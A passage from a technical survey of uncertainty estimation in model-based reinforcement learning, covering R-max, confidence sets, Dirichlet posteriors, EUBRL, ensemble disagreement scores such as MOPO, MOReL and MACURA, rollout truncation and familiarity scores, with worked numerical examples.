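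A transition table has one such coin for each combination of state, action and next state. To keep the chance of any failure below δ, the learner divides δ by the number of coins. The corridor robot, with 50 tiles and two actions, has 50 × 2 × 50 = 5,000 probabilities to estimate. Each gets a failure probability of 0.00001, which raises the threshold to 611 visits. One visit counts as a toss of all 50 coins for that state-action pair, so the 100 pairs need 61,100 visits in total.

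### R-max

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) builds a reinforcement learning algorithm around a visit threshold. The agent initially labels every state-action pair "unknown" and plans with a model that is deliberately false for unknown pairs. The model assumes that each of these pairs leads with certainty to a fictitious state where all actions earn the maximum reward. Once the agent has tried a pair often enough, it relabels the pair "known" and replaces the fictitious transition with the observed frequencies.

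Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, write the rule as two equations for Q(s,a), the estimated long-term value of action a in state s:

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s'|s,a) max Q(s',a')  if n(s,a) ≥ m

Q(s,a) = U(s,a)  otherwise

Here m is the visit threshold, R̂ is the average observed reward, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. U is an upper bound on the true value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, U can be 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

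The agent always follows the best plan under this model. With high probability, the plan either earns close to the best possible reward or has a good chance of reaching an unknown pair. The second case can't go on indefinitely, because there are finitely many pairs and each becomes known after m visits.

The threshold in the original proof is enormous. Suppose the corridor robot's best policy takes 50 steps to come close to its long-run average reward, and the robot may fall short of that average by a tenth of the maximum reward. Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula then requires at least (4 × 50 × 50 / 0.1)³ = 10¹⁵ visits to each pair. Strehl and colleagues prove tighter bounds, but acknowledge that worst-case figures can be too conservative for practical problems. An experimenter can choose a much smaller m by hand, but the guarantee then no longer holds.

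R-max assumes that unknown actions earn the maximum reward, so the agent seeks them out. To the corridor robot, an untried staircase would look like the best place in the building. R-max's guarantee limits the number of steps on which the agent acts poorly but, as Strehl and colleagues point out, not how bad those steps can be. An agent could instead stop or call a person when it reaches something unknown, but this requires other guarantees, such as those for learners with a human mentor.

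### Confidence sets for whole distributions

A flag treats a pair with 184 visits in the same way as a pair with none. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, use a set of plausible distributions that shrinks with every visit. After n visits to a pair, the set contains every distribution P̃ for which

Σ |P̃(s') − P̂(s')| ≤ √( 2 [ln(2^S − 2) − ln δ] / n )

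where S is the number of possible next states. The left-hand side is the L1 distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. The right-hand side is the radius of the set. If the observed next states are independent samples, the true distribution lies in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. The radius shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many visits. The table gives its value for δ = 0.05.

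| Visits | 2 possible next states | 3 possible next states | 50 possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

With two next states and 185 visits, the radius is 0.2. This agrees with the coin calculation, because an error of 0.1 in one probability implies an equal error in the other, for a total of 0.2. After the robot's ten attempts to drive forward from tile 4, with all 50 tiles as possible next states, the radius is 2.74. No two distributions are that far apart, so the set excludes none of them until the 19th visit.

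The bound is cautious because it has to hold for any distribution. If only three observations can follow, with the Frogger counts of 5, 3 and 2, the set includes the distribution 0.98, 0.02 and 0, even though the third observation occurred twice and would be impossible under that distribution.

Strehl and Littman's algorithm plans with the most favourable distribution in each set, which it finds by moving probability equal to half the radius from the worst next states to the best one. Suppose the robot has made 100 attempts with the same proportions as before, only three tiles are possible, and tile 6 is the most valuable and tile 4 the least. The estimates for tiles 4, 5 and 6 change from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to about 0.05, 0.7 and 0.25. A cautious agent could plan with the least favourable distribution by moving probability in the opposite direction. Strehl and Littman also analyse a simpler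 version that adds a bonus of β/√n to the estimated value of each pair, where β is a constant. Neither formula is defined for a pair with no visits, so the algorithm assigns it the maximum value, as R-max does.

Small errors in the estimates for single state-action pairs can become large errors in the value of a plan. Strehl and Littman prove that if every estimated distribution is within L1 distance b of the truth, and the rewards are exact and between 0 and 1, the estimated value of a fixed policy is wrong by at most γb/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and b = 0.2, this limit is 18. Values can't exceed 10, so the limit guarantees nothing about the value of a plan, even though reaching b = 0.2 takes 185 visits for a single pair with two possible next states. Reducing the limit to 1 would take about 60,000 visits to each such pair, before allowing for the number of pairs.

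Researchers still use confidence sets over count tables. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) applies them to an agent that learns from human comparisons of its behaviour, some of which an attacker may have reversed. The agent maximises its average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. The paper bounds the return the agent loses while learning, and the bound's term for unknown transitions is proportional to 1/α. That term is therefore 20 times as large when the agent plans for the worst 5% of episodes as when it plans for the average episode.

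### Dirichlet posteriors

A Bayesian learner needs no special rule for pairs with few or no visits, because its prior already gives an estimate for them. The usual choice is a Dirichlet prior, which acts like a number of imaginary visits. With α imaginary visits to each of K outcomes, the estimate after n(s,a) real visits is

μ = (n(s,a,s') + α) / (n(s,a) + Kα)

and the posterior variance of that probability is μ(1 − μ) / (n(s,a) + Kα + 1).

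For two outcomes, α = 1 gives a uniform prior, under which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After one visit, the estimate for the observed outcome is 2/3 and the variance is (2/9)/4 = 0.056. After 100 visits that split 50/50, the estimate is 1/2 and the variance is 0.25/103 = 0.0024.

| Counts | Evenness | Posterior variance | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | undefined | 0.083 | 0.28 |
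| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.20 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.16 |
| 50, 50 | 1 | 0.0024 | 0.007 |
| 100, 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |

The single visit is perfectly certain by evenness, and the 100 mixed visits are completely uncertain. The two epistemic measures give the opposite order, which is the right one for deciding where more data would help. In the last two rows, the variance for 50/50 is about 26 times the variance for 100/0, because the variance shrinks as the estimated probability approaches 0 or 1. Mutual information is almost the same in both rows, so with this much data it depends mainly on the number of visits.

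When there are many possible outcomes, the prior can outweigh the data. The robot reached tile 5 in seven of ten attempts. If it also counts one imaginary visit to each of 50 tiles, its estimated probability of reaching tile 5 is 8/60 = 0.13. With 0.02 imaginary visits per tile, the estimate is 0.64, much closer to the observed frequency of 0.7.

### EUBRL

In December 2025, Ma and Lee presented EUBRL, an algorithm that uses epistemic uncertainty from such posteriors to direct exploration. Earlier methods usually add an uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward. EUBRL moves weight from one to the other:

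planning reward = (1 − w) × estimated reward + w × E

E is the epistemic score for the state-action pair, which combines uncertainty about transitions and rewards. The weight w is E divided by its maximum. In part of their analysis, Ma and Lee set E to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. Suppose the maximum is 1 and the average observed reward is 0.2. After four visits, E is 0.5 and the planning reward is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. After 100 visits, E is 0.1 and the planning reward is 0.19. If the first four rewards were misleading, half of the resulting error would enter the planning reward, whereas an additive bonus would let all of it in.

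Ma and Lee prove that the number of steps on which EUBRL is more than ε from optimal grows roughly as

SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) + S²A / (ε(1 − γ)²)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The corresponding bound that Strehl and colleagues give for R-max is S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶). For the corridor robot, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to 15 million and 5 trillion. Both omit constants and logarithms, so they show how the guarantees scale and do not predict actual training times.

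The measured differences are much smaller. Ma and Lee ran two standard tests, Chain and Loop, for 1,000 steps each and averaged total reward over 500 runs. Chain has five states and random transitions, and Loop consists of two deterministic loops.

| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| Bonus proportional to 1/√n | 3,462 | not reported |
| Planning with one model sampled from the posterior | 3,158 | 377 |
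| R-max | 3,090 | 394 |
| Planning with the posterior average, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

On Chain, EUBRL's lead of 11 over the simple visit bonus is smaller than its standard error of 16. Both methods earned about 12% more than R-max. On Loop, EUBRL and R-max were almost equal, but R-max fell behind as Ma and Lee added loops, even though they let it treat a pair as known after one visit. The Loop result for planning without a bonus shows that an agent with a posterior also has to act on the uncertainty in it.

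The methods' results differed more on harder tasks. In DeepSea, an agent crosses a square grid towards a distant reward and receives a small penalty for each move. Most methods solved the deterministic version. In the random version, EUBRL with a prior that favours exploration succeeded in all 20 runs at every grid size. In LazyChain, the agent starts in the middle of a long chain and can stand still without penalty or take a penalized step. The rewards at the two ends are unequal, and the smaller one barely offsets the penalties for reaching it. EUBRL again did best. The version that measures uncertainty by mutual information had the highest overall success rate, but it took slightly more steps than the version based on variance.

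Reward and success rates show that the score directs exploration well, but not how closely it follows the observed prediction error.

Ma and Lee also prove that EUBRL can fail, using a choice between two actions. A strong but wrong prior makes epistemic uncertainty low from the start, so the agent can keep choosing the worse action indefinitely. A Dirichlet prior can cause the same problem. If it includes 1,000 imaginary visits to one outcome and one to the other, the variance is about one in a million before the agent has tried anything. A second failure, similar to the pair-seen-once problem in Frogger, can occur with the Normal-Gamma, a common prior for rewards. This prior bases epistemic uncertainty partly on how much the observed rewards vary, so the uncertainty can fall to zero too early if the rewards are all the same. Ma and Lee reduce this problem by giving the prior very little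 weight, and they still prefer it in their experiments because it adapts to noisy rewards.

### Wrong hypotheses and changing dynamics

A KWIK learner's accuracy depends on the truth being among its hypotheses. Li and colleagues require the limit on "I don't know" answers to hold even when the true hypothesis is missing, so a learner with the wrong kind of model must eventually stop answering "I don't know" and make predictions that may be false. In the noise-free case, the learner may detect that its hypotheses are all wrong, because the data can eliminate every one. The coin learner has no such check, and Li and colleagues leave the general problem open.

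The hidden level in Frogger shows how this could happen. Suppose that after a certain observation and action, a car hits the frog 10% of the time on level 1 and 40% of the time on level 5. After 185 visits on level 1, the agent labels the pair known, with an estimate near 0.1, and it keeps using that estimate on level 5 because it can't observe the level. Hoeffding's inequality only bounds the estimate's error relative to the probability that produced the samples, which here is the level 1 probability.

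The same problem arises if the environment changes. R-max builds its model from the first m visits to each pair and ignores all later ones, so if someone waxes the corridor floor after that, the robot never updates its estimate. Strehl and Littman's algorithm has the same cut-off, mainly to make the proof work. In their experiments, a very large or unlimited m gave better results.

Even without the cut-off, the uncertainty score is unreliable after a change. Suppose the robot moves forward successfully in 70% of its first 1,000 attempts and, after the waxing, in 30% of the next 1,000. The table's estimate is now 0.5, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.03 at the 95% level, but the estimate is off by 0.2 because the margin shrinks with more attempts even when the success rate has changed. Using only the most recent 185 attempts would let the robot adapt, but the margin would stay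 at about 0.1.

### States the agent has never visited

In a plain table, 1,000 visits to tile 4 provide no information about tile 5, even if the floor is identical. This makes the learner cautious in unfamiliar places, but it also has to learn every new state from scratch. With camera images as states, it would return "I don't know" at nearly every step.

Sharing data between states requires an assumption about what the states have in common. Ma and Lee tested a version of EUBRL in which all states share one Dirichlet prior, which suits navigation tasks where a step has similar effects everywhere. On LazyChain, this version needed fewer samples and succeeded more often than the version with separate priors.

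Li and colleagues describe another approach that learns each feature of the next state separately. A full table for Frogger's 1,296 observations and four actions has 6.7 million probabilities. If each feature of the next observation depended on only two features of the current one, and the agent knew which two, it would need only 3,456 probabilities and could make predictions for combinations it had never seen. But if a third feature also mattered, the agent could label those predictions as known even when they were wrong.

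## Simulated robots: disagreement in ensembles of neural networks

A neural network can make predictions for states the agent has never visited, because it fits one function to all the recorded transitions. But it doesn't record how often the agent has visited each state, so the agent needs another sign that data are scarce. The most common one is ensemble disagreement. Researchers train several networks on the same problem and measure how much their predictions differ. They have tested this mainly on simulated robots whose state is a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and velocities.

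### The probabilistic ensemble

The standard design comes from PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). PETS trains five networks, each on its own dataset of N transitions drawn at random, with replacement, from the N that the agent has recorded. Each dataset therefore repeats some transitions and omits about 37% of them. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every component of the next state.

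The five datasets contain nearly the same information where data are plentiful, so the networks should predict similar means there. The means spread out where data are scarce, because a few transitions more or less can change the fitted function.

Suppose three such networks predict how many centimetres a walking robot will move forward in its next step. Their means are 10, 13 and 16, and their variances are 1, 1 and 4. The law of total variance gives

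within-model variance = (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2

between-model variance = ((10 − 13)² + (13 − 13)² + (16 − 13)²) / 3 = 6

The total is 8, and three quarters of it comes from disagreement.

To choose an action, PETS simulates many candidate action sequences. For each sequence, it makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward by sampling from one of the networks. It averages the predicted reward over the particles, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again. In one version, each particle stays with the same network for the whole rollout. The variance split then also applies to states many steps ahead. The spread among particles of the same network is aleatoric, and the spread between the networks' averages is epistemic.

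On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than one leading model-free algorithm and 125 times fewer than another. Chua and colleagues also compared the full ensemble with simpler versions, and it did best on every task but the simplest. A single network with a predicted variance, or an ensemble of networks without one, did almost as well, and a single network that predicted only one next state did worst. PETS averages over its uncertainty but has no rule for discounting a prediction when the networks disagree.

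They also warn that a network's predicted variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data. The variance can be small even where the network has no training examples, so a single network's variance doesn't reliably show where it lacks data.

### Scores from the same ensemble

Later methods reduce the ensemble's output to one number per state-action pair, and they do so differently.

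The variance of the means is the between-model term above, so it captures only epistemic uncertainty. *MOReL* (2020), a method for learning from a fixed set of recorded data, uses the largest distance between any two members' means. This distance also measures epistemic uncertainty, but it depends only on the two most extreme members.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues presented MOPO for the same setting in *MOPO* (2020). Its uncertainty score ignores the means and takes the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. By construction, this score measures aleatoric uncertainty and not disagreement between members, although *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as epistemic and estimated by ensemble disagreement.

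The geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence compares whole distributions. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues proposed it as an uncertainty score in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024). For each pair of members, they construct an intermediate Gaussian whose precision (one divided by the variance) is the average of the two precisions, and whose mean is the precision-weighted average of the two means. They then compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, from each member to this intermediate Gaussian, and average the results over all pairs. If two members predict the same variance σ², the formula reduces to

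(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (8σ²)

This expresses the gap between the two networks' means relative to the noise they predict. A gap of 3 cm is large if both networks predict noise of 1 cm, but small if both predict noise of 5 cm.

The table applies the scores to four invented three-member predictions. The first is the example above.

| Means; variances | Variance of means | Largest distance (MOReL) | Largest standard deviation (MOPO) | Total variance | Geometric Jensen-Shannon |
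|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 13, 16; 1, 1, 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 2.08 |
| 10, 13, 16; 25, 25, 25 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 31 | 0.09 |
| 13, 13, 13; 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 13, 13, 13; 1, 1, 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0.92 |

The variance of the means and MOReL's distance each have the same value in the first two rows. MOPO's score is the same in the second and third rows, although the members disagree in only one of them. In the last row, the members predict the same average outcome but different amounts of noise, and only the divergence detects this disagreement.

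### How closely the scores follow error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several uncertainty scores with the observed prediction error on HalfCheetah and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, they trained models on data from some policies and checked the predictions on data from others. In a harder test, they trained policies inside the model with nothing to discourage them from exploiting its mistakes. They picked the five policies whose reward the model overestimated most, then replayed each imagined state and action in the true simulator to measure the error where the model would mislead an agent.

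The table shows rank correlations. A value of 1 means the score ranks the predictions in the same order as their errors, and 0 means no relation.

| Score | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
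| Square root of total variance | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Divergence of one random member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first three scores follow error fairly well, and the total spread does best in every column. For HalfCheetah, however, all three correlations drop by about 0.2 on the exploited predictions, which matter most. Ordinary correlations, which also depend on the size of the error, were lower for these scores, between 0.41 and 0.64. The scores are therefore better for ranking predictions by error than for estimating the size of each error.

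MOPO's score can do nearly as well as MOReL's here because these simulators are deterministic. The predicted variance can't come from randomness in the environment, so it must come from the network's difficulty in fitting the data, which is a kind of error. In a noisy environment, the score would also rise where the model was accurate but the outcome was random. Lu and colleagues note that research on learning from fixed datasets with a model had so far covered only deterministic environments, so their correlations don't show how the scores would compare under noise.

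The scores were also tested as alarms for unusually large errors. A randomly chosen prediction from the worst 1% had a higher total variance than a randomly chosen other prediction 93% of the time. Most alarms were still false because such large errors are rare. Averaged over alarm settings, only about 27% of the flagged predictions were among the worst 1%. The scores were worse at detecting distance from the training data. For the most distant 10% of state-action pairs, the equivalent figure to the 93% was 78%, because the ensemble's members can be accurate, and therefore agree, even far from their training data. Measuring how unfamiliar a situation is therefore requires a separate score.

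MOPO's and MOReL's scores also depend on the number of networks. Both scores are maxima, so adding networks can raise them but not lower them, and a threshold set for five networks may not suit ten. The total variance changed much less with ensemble size.

Lu and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the score, the number of networks, the rollout length and the penalty weight. The search selected the total spread as the score in 9 of 12 tasks and MOPO's score in the other 3. The average benchmark result was 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with its original settings. Because the search changed four things at once, the gain can't be attributed to the choice of score alone.

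### From one step to a whole rollout

Each uncertainty score covers one state-action pair, so the algorithm needs a rule for using the scores to decide how to treat a whole rollout. Suppose the model predicts five steps with a reward of 2 each, and the uncertainty scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 3.0 and 0.4. The table shows how four rules would treat this rollout.

| Rule | Effect on the example |
|---|---|
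| Subtract the score from the reward (MOPO, weight 1) | The total reward falls from 10 to 6 and the rollout continues |
| End in a penalty state (MOReL, threshold 1) | The fourth step leads to a large negative reward |
| Cut the rollout short (threshold 1) | The agent learns from the first three steps and discards the rest |
| Weight predictions by cumulative uncertainty | Predictions of one to three steps get 98% of the weight |

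MOPO replaces the reward r(s,a) with

r(s,a) − λ u(s,a)

where u is the uncertainty score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the model's true error, the total penalised reward in the model is a lower bound on the reward the policy will earn in reality. A policy that does well in the penalised model must then do at least as well outside it. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and error measured as the L1 distance between the predicted and true distributions, the proof sets λ to 99. The guarantee does not cover the practical algorithm, because nobody can show that the largest predicted standard deviation is always at least as large as the error. Lu and colleagues' search settled on penalty weights from 0.2 to 39, depending on the task.

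MOReL instead marks a state-action pair as unknown when the distance between members' predictions exceeds a threshold. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, any rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves to an absorbing state called HALT, where it receives a high negative reward. R-max does the reverse and draws the agent towards unknown pairs, because its agent can collect more data, while an agent with a fixed dataset can't. Yu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty has an advantage over HALT because it lets the policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

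The fifth step in the example shows a weakness of subtracting scores one by one. Its score is only 0.4, but it starts from a state that the model predicted with a score of 3.0. If that state was wrong, the fifth step is a confident prediction from a state that will not occur. Cutting the rollout at the fourth step avoids this. But Lu and colleagues found that errors often came in spikes, after which a rollout could return to valid states, so stopping early can also discard useful predictions.

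MACURA, an algorithm by Frauenknecht and colleagues, trains a policy on model rollouts of at most ten steps. Each rollout begins in a recorded state and ends early if the geometric Jensen-Shannon score reaches a threshold. To update the threshold each round, the algorithm takes the 95th percentile of the scores after the first predicted step, where predictions should still be close to the training data. It averages this figure over all rounds so far and multiplies the result by a factor ξ, which the researcher chooses.

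On five simulated robots, MACURA learned faster than earlier methods of the same type in most cases. Its accuracy depended on the factor ξ, and the chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 30 across robots. A fixed multiple of "normal" uncertainty therefore doesn't indicate the same risk for every robot. Setting ξ too large let the policy exploit model errors. Setting it too small also made learning unstable, probably because the policy trained on too narrow a range of situations.

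They also tested other scores in the same algorithm on a simulated humanoid. The variance of the means and the total variance both worked, but less well than the divergence. The divergence of one random member from the rest allowed good early progress but then caused training to fail. That score had almost no correlation with error in Lu and colleagues' tests. These results support using the divergence to decide when to stop rollouts, but they come from one task with five runs per setting.

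A threshold on each step does not stop small errors from building up over a long rollout. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second limit, on the uncertainty accumulated since the rollout began. With both limits, a one-wheeled robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional controller. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar threshold to mark the region where a safety filter must keep a robot.

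### Adaptive rollout truncation

Those methods use disagreement while training a policy. In September 2026, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz's *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* applied it to training the model itself. Some robot models are trained to predict many steps in a row from their own outputs, to make them accurate over long rollouts. Early in training this wastes computation, because the later steps start from states that are already badly wrong. Their method stops each training rollout when the model's uncertainty gets too high, which should make rollouts longer as the model improves.

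The model has one recurrent network, which summarises the last 32 steps, and five small prediction heads that each output a mean and a variance. During a warm-up period, each head trains on its own resampled dataset. The uncertainty score is the variance of the five means. The comparison method is dropout, which switches off random units in a single network. Its uncertainty score is the variance across ten predictions, each made with different units switched off.

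The threshold comes from the model's uncertainty at the end of the warm-up, which consists of 50 rounds of one-step prediction and 10 rounds of full-length rollouts. In the main setting, the researchers take the median uncertainty score at the second predicted step during the last ten rounds, average it over at least three training runs, and keep this value fixed for all later runs. It was 0.081 for ANYmal-D, a simulated four-legged robot, and 0.133 for Ant, another simulated walker. After the warm-up, a rollout stops when the average score reaches the threshold, but never before the fourth step or after the 32nd.

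The table gives results for ANYmal-D on about 6 million recorded transitions. Errors are in standard deviations of the data, so always predicting the average state would give an error of about 1.

| Training method | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 steps after the warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
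| Earlier model (RWM-U) | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
| Adaptive, five heads | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The step counts for the eight-step and adaptive methods are those needed to match the accuracy of the 32-step method. Adaptive truncation matched that accuracy with 72% fewer steps and, by a direct count of arithmetic operations, 70% less computation. Training on eight steps gave the lowest error over 32 steps but the highest over 160. The adaptive model was the most accurate over long rollouts, which matter more for training a policy. It also learned faster than the 32-step method on Ant.

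Dropout worked poorly. At dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.4, the score rarely let rollouts run past the four-step minimum. Rollouts grew longer during training only at a rate of 0.8, and the result was still less accurate than the five heads with the same amount of computation.

In a further experiment, Zymla and colleagues recorded how rollout length changed during an adaptive run, then trained a new model on the same schedule without using the uncertainty score. The new model was just as accurate, within the variation between runs. The gain in accuracy thus comes from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them at a suitable pace. Disagreement helped find that pace without trial and error, but the result is weak evidence that it identified the individual rollouts on which the model was wrong.

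The researchers also used the finished model to train walking policies with a MOPO-style penalty. Increasing the penalty reduced the gap between the reward the model predicted and the reward in the simulator. Policies trained in the adaptive model did not clearly differ from those trained in the 32-step one.

### Why members can agree and be wrong

All of these methods detect errors through disagreement, so they can miss errors that the ensemble members share. Suppose the true relation is y = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each member can fit only a straight line. With plenty of data, every member finds almost the same best line, y = 1/3. The variance of the means is then close to zero everywhere, although the prediction is off by 1/3 at x = 0 and by 2/3 at x = 1. More data would make the members agree even more closely.

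*Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota and colleagues, 2020) calls this model inadequacy and shows that it can ruin an agent's performance. The researchers fitted networks of different sizes to a wavy curve. With large networks, ensemble variance was high outside the training range and low inside it, as it should be. Small networks could not fit the curve, and their ensemble variance did not show where the errors were. The variance that a single network learned to predict did show this, because a network can reduce its loss by predicting a wide distribution wherever it can't fit the data. In the straight-line example, the ideal predicted variance would equal the squared error, which is 1/9 at x = 0 and 4/9 at x = 1.

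They then tested both scores on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing its tip up to a target height. The agent planned with selective value expansion, the weighting rule in the rollout table. It estimates an action's long-term value several times, using one, two, three or more predicted steps before switching to its ordinary value estimate. The weight of each version is proportional to

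exp(−(u₁ + … + u_h) / τ)

where the sum is the uncertainty accumulated over its h predicted steps and τ controls how quickly the weight falls. (The 98% in the example assumes τ = 1.)

With a model of only four hidden units, planning that weighted every prediction equally severely impaired learning. Weighting by the predicted variance prevented this, and the agent learned faster than one without a model. Weighting by ensemble variance worked about as well at first, but performance later collapsed, presumably because the ensemble members had converged on the same wrong predictions. In a separate test with 20 such networks, ensemble variance became a worse guide to error as training went on, while the predicted variance became a better one. The sum of the two correlated best with error throughout.

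This agrees with the larger robot experiments, where total variance followed error best. It also qualifies the earlier finding that disagreement alone, the epistemic term, is the better guide to which data to collect. When an agent has to decide whether to rely on a prediction, it should also count the spread within each model. In their 2026 paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues similarly treat disagreement as a sign of model error only if the networks have enough capacity.

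Shared data are a second cause of false agreement. Resampling can repeat or omit recorded transitions, but it can't add new ones. If no robot in the dataset ever walked on ice, none of the five resampled datasets contains ice, and any disagreement about ice would come from the networks' random starting weights. Resampling also can't supply information missing from the state, so none of five networks trained on Frogger's four features could account for the level.

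Members with the same architecture also tend to share blind spots. Lu and colleagues point to feature collapse, in which a network maps very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation and so treats an unfamiliar state like a familiar one. Zymla and colleagues' five heads share a single recurrent network, so none of them can use information that the network loses. Image-based world models face a similar risk when their ensemble members predict from one shared latent state.

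### Uncertainty about value instead of state

The predicted variance has its own weakness, which Talvitie, Shao and colleagues examined in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In their test problem, Go-Right, an agent walks down a corridor towards a prize, which it wins if it arrives just as a status light reaches full brightness. The light follows a fixed pattern that depends on its last two values, but the model is given only the current one, so the light always appears random. Predicted variance is therefore high at every step, even in the middle of the corridor, where the light hardly matters. An agent that used the weighting rule with this score almost stopped using its model and did no better than one without a model.

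Talvitie and colleagues measured uncertainty about the value estimate as the variance of the values from up to 40 sampled rollouts. This worked in Go-Right, where two lights have to come on to signal a win. The model assigns each light a one-in-three chance of coming on, so its predicted chance of winning, p, is 1/9. They then raised the number of prize lights to ten, which made the task no harder but lowered p to (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. If winning adds X to the value, the variance is p(1 − p)X², so it drops by a factor of about 5,800 although the model's mistake is the same. The agent therefore treated a false prediction as reliable and did worse than one without a model.

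The range between the highest and lowest possible value does not depend on these probabilities. But a win with a predicted probability of 1 in 59,049 appears in a set of 40 sampled rollouts less than 0.1% of the time, so sampling usually misses the top of the range. Bounding-box inference avoids sampling by carrying a range of possible values for each component of the state through the rollout and deriving a range for the plan's value. With hand-written models, the change from two lights to ten had no effect on bounding-box inference.

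Results with learned models were less clear. With decision trees and ten lights, bounding boxes were the only method that beat learning without a model. With neural networks, their advantage was smaller because each layer widens the bounds it receives from the previous one. On Acrobot with decision trees, the simple predicted variance from the 2020 work did best, and Talvitie and colleagues could not explain why. That method lost most of its lead when they added an irrelevant random number to the state.

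Bounding boxes also do not replace an ensemble. Their limits come from outcomes the agent has already observed, so the limits can be far too narrow where data are scarce. Talvitie and colleagues leave combining the two methods to future work.

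## Hopper and StarCraft II: familiarity scores and attribution to features

An uncertainty score can alert a person to a situation that is hard to predict, but it doesn't show why. IxDRL, a toolkit that Sequeira and Gervasio released in 2023, has tools for finding these situations and for explaining them. It extends their Frogger framework to neural-network agents, replacing the table of counts with scores computed from whatever networks the agent has learned.

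The toolkit has seven kinds of score, each scaled between −1 and 1. Five describe the agent's policy and its estimates of long-term value. For example, confidence is high when the policy strongly favours one action. The other two describe the environment. Familiarity is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, and stochasticity is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. Sequeira and Gervasio tested the toolkit on three agents, and which of these two scores they could compute depended on what each agent had learned.

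| Agent | What it learns | Familiarity | Stochasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, the one-legged robot | An ensemble of transition models, a policy and a value estimate | Yes | Yes |
| Breakout, a video game | A distribution over the long-term value of each action | No | Yes |
| StarCraft II, a combat game | A policy and a value estimate | No | No |

### The familiarity score

Familiarity compares the next states that K separately trained models predict for the same state and action:

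F = 1 − (2/K²) Σ d(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is model i's prediction, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. The intended range of −1 to 1 suggests that the sum runs over all ordered pairs, in which case familiarity is one minus twice the average distance. For example, if the distances among three models are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, each counts twice, so the sum is 1.2 and the familiarity is 1 − (2/9) × 1.2 = 0.73. Familiarity is 1 when the models agree completely.

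The average includes each model's distance to itself, which is always zero, so familiarity depends on the number of models, as MOPO's and MOReL's scores do. If every two different models are 0.3 apart, familiarity is 0.6 with three models and 0.46 with ten.

Sequeira and Gervasio use the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two predicted states. With this choice, familiarity is a version of the variance of the means from the robot experiments. The average cosine distance over all ordered pairs equals the variance of the predictions after scaling each to length 1, so

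F = 1 − 2 × (variance of the scaled predictions)

This scaling can hide important disagreements. Suppose two models both predict that a joint will turn at 10 radians per second, but one predicts that the robot's torso will be 1 metre above the ground and the other that it will be on the ground. The cosine distance is only 0.005, so familiarity is 0.995, because the large joint speed dominates both vectors. Standardising each component first would reduce the problem. When models output distributions, the toolkit can also compare these using a divergence. The Hopper models output distributions, so this weakness may not affect the published Hopper result.

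### The stochasticity score

For Hopper, stochasticity is calculated from the variance that the transition models predict. For Breakout, it is calculated from the distribution over each action's long-term value, so it measures uncertainty about reward rather than the next state.

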